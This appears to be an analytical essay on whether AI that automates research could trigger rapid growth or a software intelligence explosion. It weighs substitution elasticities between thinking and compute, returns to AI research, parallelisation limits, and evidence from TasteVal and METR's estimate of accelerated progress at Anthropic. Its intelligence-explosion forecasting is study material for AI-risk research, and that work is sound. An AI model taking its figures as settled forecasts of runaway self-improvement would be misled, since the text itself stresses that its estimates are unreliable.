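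In the American data that Growiec and colleagues used, research capital per unit of research labour did not quite double in 51 years. Most of the historical evidence comes from changes of about this size or smaller. Such evidence can show that people and equipment both mattered, but it barely constrains forecasts of how much a thousandfold increase in only one of them would speed up research.

### The ceiling with fixed equipment

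When the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to what extra thinking can achieve with a fixed amount of equipment. In the two-input formula for research effort F, the exponent on research labour L is then negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. Only the term for equipment K, with its weight γ, remains:

$$F_{\max}=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

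A team that divides its budget well spends a share s on equipment equal to the equipment term's share of the two terms added together. Dividing the maximum by the starting level F₀ therefore gives

$$\frac{F_{\max}}{F_0}=\left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

If equipment takes a third of research spending and the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and research effort can at most triple. At an elasticity of 1, the formula no longer applies, because there is no ceiling.

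| Share of spending on inputs that do not grow | Ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 1.5 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| One-third | 3 | 13 | 81 |
| One-tenth | 10 | 215 | 10,000 |

The one-third row uses the non-labour share of research spending in rich countries. But the other two-thirds pays for hands-on work as well as thinking. If researchers spend half their time building, handling and measuring things, automating only their thinking leaves two-thirds of spending on inputs that do not grow, so the ceilings in the top row apply.

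These ceilings apply to research effort, and it takes a large rise in effort to produce a century of progress in a decade. Suppose that effort jumps to F times its old level and stays there. If technology A starts at 1 and was growing at a yearly rate g, Jones's equation gives

$$A(t)^{\beta}=1+\beta\, g\, F^{\lambda}\, t$$

With the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, A reaches 3.5 after ten years only if F is about 250. If equipment takes a third of spending and does not grow, F can get that high only if the elasticity is at least 0.83. Growiec and colleagues' preferred estimates fall just short of this, although they do not really measure equipment. The ceiling on F also rises steeply near that point, from 81 at an elasticity of 0.8 to almost 20,000 at 0.9. No existing estimate is accurate enough to show whether F could reach 250.

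The ceiling rises in proportion to the amount of equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect strong incentives to add equipment. People whose thinking AI had replaced could run experiments under its direction, and robots could take over later. These changes would take time, but they would make a ceiling based on today's equipment too low for the later years of the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to get much more out of each experiment. It could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful ones, reanalyse old data, and replace some physical tests with simulations. However, the elasticity already measures how well thinking can make up for missing equipment, so their argument is a reason to expect a high elasticity. Adding a separate gain for better experiments on top of a high elasticity would count the same effect twice.

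Their best example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years to produce what it did in one. But AlphaFold learned from shapes that experimenters had already measured, and drug designers still need experiments for details it does not supply.

### A fixed budget

Benjamin Jones fixes the research budget and lets the team choose how much equipment to buy. If thinking becomes free, a team that used to spend a third of its money on equipment can spend all of it on equipment. It then has three times as much, and the ceiling is three times as high. In general the limit becomes

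$$\left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

which is 9 at an elasticity of 0.5, 39 at 0.7 and 243 at 0.8. This assumes that the team can buy more equipment at the old price. Jones defends the assumption on the grounds that R&D is only about 3 percent of the economy. It is realistic for one laboratory, but if every laboratory tried to triple its stock of electron microscopes in the same year, the price would rise and most of them would have to wait.

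In Jones's model, the effect of AI on research depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back research overall. The last of these corresponds to the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which he thinks is around 0.5 in many fields. A 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated this elasticity for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it was below 1 in all of them and about 0.5 in the typical one. But the study compared teams with different people, so it measured how well one researcher makes up for another. A machine might be a better or worse substitute.

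Jones also observes that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large statistical regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up by anything close to that much. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's estimate that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

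The experience with computers is good evidence against easy substitution. If calculation took 5 percent of research spending in 1970 and the elasticity were 2, making calculation 100 million times more productive would have made research about 250,000 times faster. At an elasticity of 1, it would have made research only about 2.5 times faster, which could easily go unnoticed over fifty years in which ideas were getting harder to find. The experience with computers therefore does little to show whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 1, and the ceiling on research speed depends on which it is.

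Calculation is also only one kind of thinking. Charles Jones points out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI that could make those decisions well would remove some of the limits that remained after computers took over the arithmetic.

The table gives the limits in Benjamin Jones's model at an elasticity of 0.5 if AI becomes infinitely good at the tasks it takes over from people. Jones gives the figures of 4 and 225, and the others follow from his formula.

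| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible speed-up if all other research machines also become infinitely productive | Highest possible speed-up if they stay as they are |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50 percent | 9 times | 2.25 times |
| 90 percent | 225 times | 6.25 times |
| 100 percent | No limit | 9 times |

In both columns, extending AI to more tasks speeds up research far more than improving it at tasks it can already do. The 225-fold limit requires telescopes, centrifuges and laboratory buildings to become infinitely productive too, and Jones cautions that such large gains are harder to reach if they do not. The last column is therefore the better guide to automating thinking alone. The figures describe the initial speed-up, which shrinks as the easier ideas run out.

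Jones calls AI "transformative" if it makes progress ten times faster. At an elasticity of 0.5, he finds that this requires AI to take over about half of human research tasks, even if AI and all other machines are infinitely good at what they do. Amodei has imagined millions of AI geniuses working in a data centre. They would fall short of Jones's threshold if more than half of the tasks had to happen outside a computer. A much smaller acceleration would still matter over a long period. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be nearly 50 times today's level instead of about 15 times.

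### What automation contributed to past growth

Benjamin Jones's emphasis on the range of tasks has some historical support. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much automation contributed to American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. The paper covers all private business, of which research is only a small part.

Jones and Tonetti's model divides production into tasks that complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and either people or machines can do each task. A firm switches a task to machines once they become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve at the task faster than people would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference is at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

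They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. They find that at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, and output would have depended more and more on everything else. Capital's share of income at the end of the period would have been almost nothing, instead of the actual 42 percent.

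Computers give some idea of what happens when only some tasks are automated. Their share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent recently, even though computing power grew enormously. It would have fallen much further if people had not kept finding new tasks for computers.

The 87 percent figure is much less certain than it looks. Nobody has records of which tasks machines did in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one. They call this measurement "heroic". By these estimates, the share of automated tasks rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation had proceeded at half the estimated rate, machines' measured advantage over people would nearly vanish. The paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case.

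The lost growth also varies with the elasticity. It is 57 percent at 0.1 and 134 percent at 0.5, where productivity would have fallen. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti put the loss at essentially all growth. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes only around half of past growth to automation.

The number is less certain than the general point that improving machines at the jobs they already have brings smaller and smaller gains when tasks complement one another. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that thinking work accounts for about a third of American GDP. If AI made that work infinitely productive and nothing else changed, the formula used for the research ceiling implies that GDP would rise by only 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, or 50 percent at 0.5. These are one-off gains in the output of existing goods, and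 they leave out any new technology that the extra thinking might produce.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti include new technology by adding an equation for ideas. More automation raises output, part of the output pays for research, and the resulting ideas make further automation worthwhile. They simulate this loop with two sets of numbers. In one, machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry.

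| | Automation continues as before | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth in 2040 | Slightly above 2 percent | Nearly 10 percent |
| Later path | 2.5 percent growth in 2075 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In the slower simulation, income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. These figures come from the March draft. In May, Charles Jones showed somewhat faster versions, in which growth in the computer-industry case reaches 13 percent by 2040.

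Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strong the feedback loop is. Jones and Tonetti measure this strength with a number, and growth accelerates without limit if it is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slower simulation and 2.06 in the faster one. In the January draft, it was above 1 even in the slower simulation, so small revisions can change whether growth eventually explodes. The revisions made much less difference to the next few decades, since even the earlier draft had income in 2060 only 19 percent above the constant-growth path.

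Coey objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, which raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real inventors would have strong reasons to work on whatever was holding production back. British inventors did this during the cotton shortage of the 1860s, but their machines removed only part of the extra waste, so such inventions can relieve a shortage without ending it.

Coey also points out that the model has no separate role for AI that improves AI, and that its numbers come from decades before anything like current AI existed. AI might help scientists combine earlier work or choose better experiments, which would change the idea equation itself. These objections are reasonable, but Coey offers no alternative estimates and acknowledges that building a model with these features is much harder than suggesting them.

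The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the framework but expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030. Human labour would then no longer be the weak link, and the blog forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. If the robots arrived on time, the slower simulation would clearly be wrong. But the forecast depends on automating physical work as well as thought, so the blog agrees with Jones and Tonetti that physical work is a serious limit until robots can do it. The blog also expects other limits, such as energy, to remain afterwards.

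Neither simulation isolates the effect of automating thinking. In the model, research uses the same mix of inputs as ordinary production, so automation spreads through both together. To forecast the effect of automating thinking alone, we have to estimate how much of each field's work is thinking.

### Mathematics and drug development

Nearly all the work in pure mathematics is thinking, so Benjamin Jones thinks a superintelligent AI could speed up progress there enormously. The resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which Carollo and colleagues cite as a case of AI speeding up research, fits his view.

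Searching for a proof with AI takes expensive computers, but no laboratory, materials, test subjects or waiting for experiments. If everything except thinking accounts for only a tenth of spending in mathematics and those inputs stay fixed, automating thinking could make research at most 10 times faster at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 215 times faster at 0.7. In a field where those inputs account for a third of spending, the limits are 3 and 13 times. We can't tell from one solved problem how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving.

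Drug development has many more steps outside a computer. Benjamin Jones lists the steps for a cancer drug: finding the mutation responsible, working out the shape and behaviour of the protein involved, designing a compound that blocks it, and testing the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold made one part vastly faster, but Jones notes that it did not speed up the whole process much.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three years for research that is mostly thinking and seven for tests. If thinking took no time, the drug would still take seven years, so development would be only about 1.4 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. It gives the same ceiling as an elasticity of 0.5 with equipment fixed, but uses shares of time instead of shares of spending.

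Better thinking could still increase the number of successful drugs. If only one in ten compounds that enter trials works, and AI raised that to five in ten by choosing better compounds, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Testing each drug would still take seven years. A decade has room for one complete round of tests and part of a second, so researchers could apply the results of a complete round only once. A century of ordinary drug development has room for many rounds, and it is hard to see how thinking could replace what researchers learn from patients in each one.

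Some of the waiting comes from regulation rather than biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Cleverer drug designers could not shorten delays like this, though governments could.

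MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fast fields can make up for slow ones, because overall progress is an average across fields. Benjamin Jones doubts that a simple average is right for the economy. If half of all fields became 100 times faster and the other half did not change, overall progress would be about 50 times faster under a simple average, but just under twice as fast with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between fields. Advances in mathematics, for example, cannot help people live much longer unless they also advance medicine.

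Agriculture shows how this happens. It once employed most American workers, and its productivity then rose enormously, but people wanted only so much more food. As MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, farming shrank to less than 1 percent of American GDP, so further productivity gains there now add very little to GDP.

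## AI research and the supply of computing power

AI research falls between pure mathematics, which needs little besides thought, and drug development, which has to wait for results from patients. Researchers can test most ideas by training one model with a new method and another with the old one, which takes chips and electricity but no animal studies or clinical trials. The main inputs are therefore thinking and experimental compute, the computing power an AI developer uses to test research ideas. Because there are so few other inputs, it is easier than in most fields to study how far thinking and compute can replace each other.

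AI research also adds to the supply of researchers. If a developer finds a way to run its AI systems on half as many chips, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which can look for the next improvement. If this loop makes AI progress accelerate while the stock of chips stays the same, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches top researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers. But a chip cannot run an AI researcher and an experiment at the same time.

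Sam Altman has said that OpenAI was short first of research ideas, then of computing power, and for a time of good data, according to *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, a Chinese news item from 华尔街见闻. He still considers computing power the main limit, despite recent research breakthroughs. The checks OpenAI runs before training a large model now use as much computing power as training a whole model did 18 months earlier. If experiments have to grow along with the models, a developer can buy far more chips and still be unable to run more experiments.

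### Two opposite estimates

Whether experiments have to grow in this way decides the answer in the main statistical study. Whitfill and Wu collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They wanted to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute K and staff L. Their method relies on how developers respond to prices:

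$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\text{constant}+\sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p}$$

Here w is the average wage and p is the price of a unit of computing. If labor and computing can easily replace each other, developers should buy much more computing per employee when its price falls.

This equation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, developers use six times as much compute per employee and their spending on it triples relative to their wage bill. At that elasticity, thinking and compute are strong substitutes, so a fixed stock of chips would not limit how far research could grow.

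Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments it can pay for, at close to the size of the developer's largest models:

$$E=x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

T is the compute used to train the developer's models, and x adjusts for what can be learned from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, x is 1,000. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make thinking and large experiments perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

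The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to staff, while large experiments became more expensive. Developers spent a growing share of their money on compute as its relative price fell, as they would if compute and staff were substitutes. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. If such experiments and staff were complements, developers would spend a growing share on experiments as their relative price rose, which fits the data in the second version.

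Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they accept that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it.

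The data for the first version are somewhat better. But if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of the training runs to the equation should not have changed the elasticity, and it fell from 2.58 to about zero. Developers also had a reason to buy chips unrelated to replacing staff, since they were finding that larger models worked better. This would raise the first estimate even if researchers could not make up for missing compute at all.

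### Davidson's ceiling

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a fixed supply of chips would probably not slow the loop much until its late stages. He starts from the same two-input formula, with equal weights on thinking and compute. Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital elsewhere in the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With these values, the formula limits the speed-up from unlimited thinking to between about 2 and 100 times. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing gives a limit of about 6 times.

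Davidson considers a cap below tenfold implausible for AI research, and he doubts that it is even as low as thirtyfold. A cap of about thirtyfold corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83. He thinks the true elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, so thirtyfold is the bottom of his preferred range.

Davidson says that a very large number of AI researchers could use the same chips to run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, speed up every piece of the software and test better ideas. Someone running a washing machine factory has few such options, so manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. Estimates from manufacturing also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers compared a company full of median researchers with one where everyone was as good as the first company's best. Their median guess was that the second would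 progress six times faster.

These are sensible reasons to expect more substitution than in a factory, but they don't establish a value for the elasticity. Davidson derives his range from his view of how high the ceiling must be, which he bases on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers. One of his examples, that AI systems doing research could in principle replace computing with thought by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, is also weak. Their thinking would itself run on chips, and would need far more of them than the experiment does.

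With 100 times as much thinking and the same chips, research is 6 times faster if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and chips is 0.83, and 10 times faster if it is 1. With 100,000 times as much thinking, research is 20 times faster at 0.83 and 316 times faster at 1. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that, at some point, less than a year of software improvements will be worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, with no new hardware.

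### Compute has grown faster than staff

The two-input formula is symmetrical, so it also limits how much extra chips can help a fixed number of people. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of compute could more than double their output. AI developers have increased their computing power much faster than their staff, and no such ceiling has been obvious. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022, and its staff about 2.3-fold. If the extra chips had been of little use without more people, OpenAI would have had good reason to shift spending from compute to hiring.

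This is evidence against a very low elasticity, but it is weaker than it looks. At those rates, compute spending per employee only quadruples in three years. Starting from equal amounts at an elasticity of 0.5, that would raise output per researcher by 60 percent, while even unlimited compute would raise it by only 100 percent, so the limit would be hard to detect. Chips also became cheaper, so compute grew faster than spending on it. But if experiments have to grow in proportion to the models, the number of useful experiments per researcher may not have grown at all.

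Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If algorithmic progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

His reply makes an elasticity of zero hard to believe, at least if x stayed the same. But researchers may have become better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, which would raise x and make up for the missing experiments. If so, the important question is whether AI researchers can raise x further. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because people can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but other small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models.

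Better software also helps with experiments directly. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The efficiency gain does not help if the experiments have to match the largest models, because developers use the more efficient algorithm to make those models better.

### The returns condition

Even if chips were no obstacle, the loop would speed up only if software improved faster than the effort needed to improve it. The idea production function makes this precise. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A. If research effort rises in proportion as well, Jones's equation becomes

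$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=\delta A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

with the number of chips included in δ. Growth accelerates if λ, which allows for duplicated work, is larger than β, which measures how fast further improvements get harder. Researchers usually express this through the returns to research, r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort eventually more than doubles software efficiency, which more than doubles the number of AI researchers. If r is below 1, each round adds too few researchers to keep up with the harder problems, and progress slows down.

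In steady growth, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. A high r alone does not cause an explosion. The record of chip research implies an r of about 5, but better chips could not take over the engineers' work, so the number of engineers did not grow with the number of transistors.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if returns stayed at that level and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The table gives Ho and Whitfill's estimates for two of the areas, along with Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer chess and Tadepalli's for the efficiency of running AI models.

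| Area | Returns r | Range | One-third of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.63 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.42 |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.36 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.28 |

Three of the four ranges include 1. The inputs are also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort, but they point out that language models rely on methods from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the research behind them.

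The last column shows what happens if compute is an input too. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending at a leading developer goes on compute. Suppose that the elasticity between thinking and compute is exactly 1, so that research effort is

$$F=K^{2/3}L^{1/3}$$

If the number of AI researchers doubles while the chips stay the same, F rises by only 26 percent (a factor of 2^(1/3)). The loop then accelerates only if r is above 3, and every central estimate of r is below that.

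Counting compute as a research input also lowers the estimate of r. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, software efficiency roughly tripled each year while staff grew 2.3-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors gives an r of about 1.3. But if compute, which grew 3.7-fold, made up two-thirds of the input, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software efficiency. That puts r just under 1, even without assuming a fixed supply of chips.

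How much these corrections matter depends on the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu show that if it is above 1, AI researchers can eventually replace experimental compute and the full r applies. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and the loop can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software advances. They consider a negative β implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion by themselves. Progress could still speed up temporarily before research effort reaches the ceiling.

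All of these estimates come from years in which staff, chips and software grew together, so other explanations could also fit the growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in compute drives improvements in algorithms, which rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. They fit the model to the steady growth of both compute and AI abilities between 2019 and 2025.

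Tadepalli adds the condition that AI must take on new research tasks quickly enough, as well as become more efficient at those it can already do, because the tasks left to people would otherwise limit overall progress. He estimates how quickly AI takes on new tasks from the length of the tasks it can complete. On his central figures, AI takes on new tasks more than three times as fast as it needs to, while efficiency only just meets its condition. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that covered the uncertainty in his inputs. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. His model deliberately leaves out experimental compute, and a fixed supply of chips for experiments would make the conditions harder to meet.

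### Experiments that have to follow one another

A developer with millions of AI researchers also has to find useful work for all of them at once. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in the next ten minutes however many engineers joined the project. The engineers would have to find improvements, install and test them, and learn from the results before trying again. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test more changes at the same time. Trammell calls tools like this "parallelization technology", and argues that the pace of research is limited by either the total research inputs or the ability to use them together, whichever is scarcer.

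In AI research, part of the problem is that each step of a training run depends on the one before. More chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run. According to Chan and colleagues, a large run can take three months or more. Researchers also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating one another's work. AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share their notes and don't need to be trained individually, but at present they also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

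With this limit, returns above 1 no longer guarantee an explosion. If the ability to work in parallel improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the loop accelerates as in the simple model. If it improves more slowly than the supply grows but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate.

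Trammell thinks that a lack of research inputs usually limited past technological progress more than a lack of ways to use them together. This agrees with the view that more research effort would have brought faster progress. But his research inputs include equipment as well as people, so his view does not show that thinking was the scarce input. He offers it as a judgement, not a measurement. It is also a poor guide to research with millions of AI researchers, because no research team has ever grown that fast.

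Nobody has good estimates of how quickly the ability to work in parallel improves. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. Researchers could then find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

### Better choices of experiment

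*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether thinking can replace compute. It tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. A "Researcher", either an AI model or a human expert, described each experiment in words, and a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. The coding system was the same for both, so differences in programming skill should not have affected the results. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing.

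Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each problem, and models were compared with the better attempt. If an expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model got a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. In 2023, GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

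Thinking replaced compute here, because better choices reached the same result with less computing on the same chip and coding system. But a saving of a bit more than half doesn't show how far the replacement can go. At an elasticity of 0.83, thinking would have to improve a great deal before the ceiling became visible, and a gain of this size on small problems doesn't rule out an elasticity of 0.5. The multiplier also measures time on one chip. A developer could finish sooner with the same hardware, but might not get the same result in the same time with half the hardware, because one experiment often depends on the result of the last.

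Progress in the models' final scores has been less dramatic. Relative to the expert's score after the full 40 hours, the best models' scores have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for ideas new to the research literature and found none. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The experts did not invent anything new either, so the test provides little evidence about ideas that change how a field works.

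One part of the study comes closer to varying only the amount of thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting. It began to predict results and to decide beforehand when to abandon an experiment. It then needed about 28 percent less computing to reach a given score, though the difference could be due to chance, and the total cost of a run rose by 53 percent.

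That cost matters because AI models also run on chips, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not count in the 40 hours. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. At their price of $2.50 an hour, the experiments account for at most $100 of that, so at least $182 paid for running AI models. Halving the cost of a $100 experiment would save only $50, which is less than the models cost to run. The trade-off would be much better for an experiment that costs millions of dollars, if models can choose such experiments equally well.

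Real research is also less clearly defined than the test. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so that the models had to work out their own measure of progress, the multipliers fell by about half, though with only four problems this could be chance. The test also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. On that choice, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals was better only 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. It put agreement among the researchers themselves at 77 percent.

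### Faster work inside AI companies

Companies' own records mostly measure how much work AI does, not how much compute it saves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The results vary a lot by type of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

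These figures show machines replacing human labour. An agent that does three hours of a researcher's work lets the researcher set up more experiments, but each experiment needs as many chips as before. Some of the tasks could also save compute. If an agent notices at midnight that a training run has gone wrong, the developer can stop the run then instead of wasting computing time until morning. Better code for running models would free chips for other uses, but the agents did worst at writing it. The success rates do not measure how much computing either kind of work has saved.

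METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

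METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the estimate is right, it is good evidence that machine thinking can speed up AI research when the supply of chips is growing at roughly its usual rate. It does not show what would happen if that supply stopped growing, because compute was still growing during the acceleration. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

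A doubling is also well below most of the proposed ceilings. At equal weights, a fixed supply of chips would keep research from more than doubling in speed only if the elasticity were about 0.5 or lower. All of METR's measurements are compatible with both Davidson's thirtyfold figure and the sixfold cap from manufacturing.

### Better software and more chips

Developers can copy better software onto every chip they own within hours. Whitfill and Wu report that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the time needed to train language models by 1 percent. The gain is small, but the next round of research could use it immediately. Chan and colleagues focus on software because hardware improvements usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

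AI can also help design better chips. Much of this work is thinking, and engineers already do it on computers. But a better design does not improve the chips developers already own. A factory has to make new ones, and engineers have to find out why some fail, which simulations can only partly show. Suppose a new generation of chips takes two years to design and three years to bring into full production, including work on the plant. If AI made design instant, the wait would fall from five years to three. In those three years, a developer could improve its software dozens of times.

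Making more chips of an existing design requires even less new thinking and even more of the other inputs. Manufacturers need plants, specialised machines and pure materials, and the finished chips need data centres and electricity. Better ideas, such as a way to get more working chips from the same plant, would ease some of these limits. Others depend on construction workers, suppliers and permits.

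More chips are the surest way past the limits on software. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so research effort can double even if researchers and experiments can't substitute for each other. The gain may be smaller because it is difficult to use so many researchers at once. Doubling the researchers without adding chips may achieve much less. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. Such an explosion could go much further than one in software alone, but no faster than people or robots can build chip plants and power stations.
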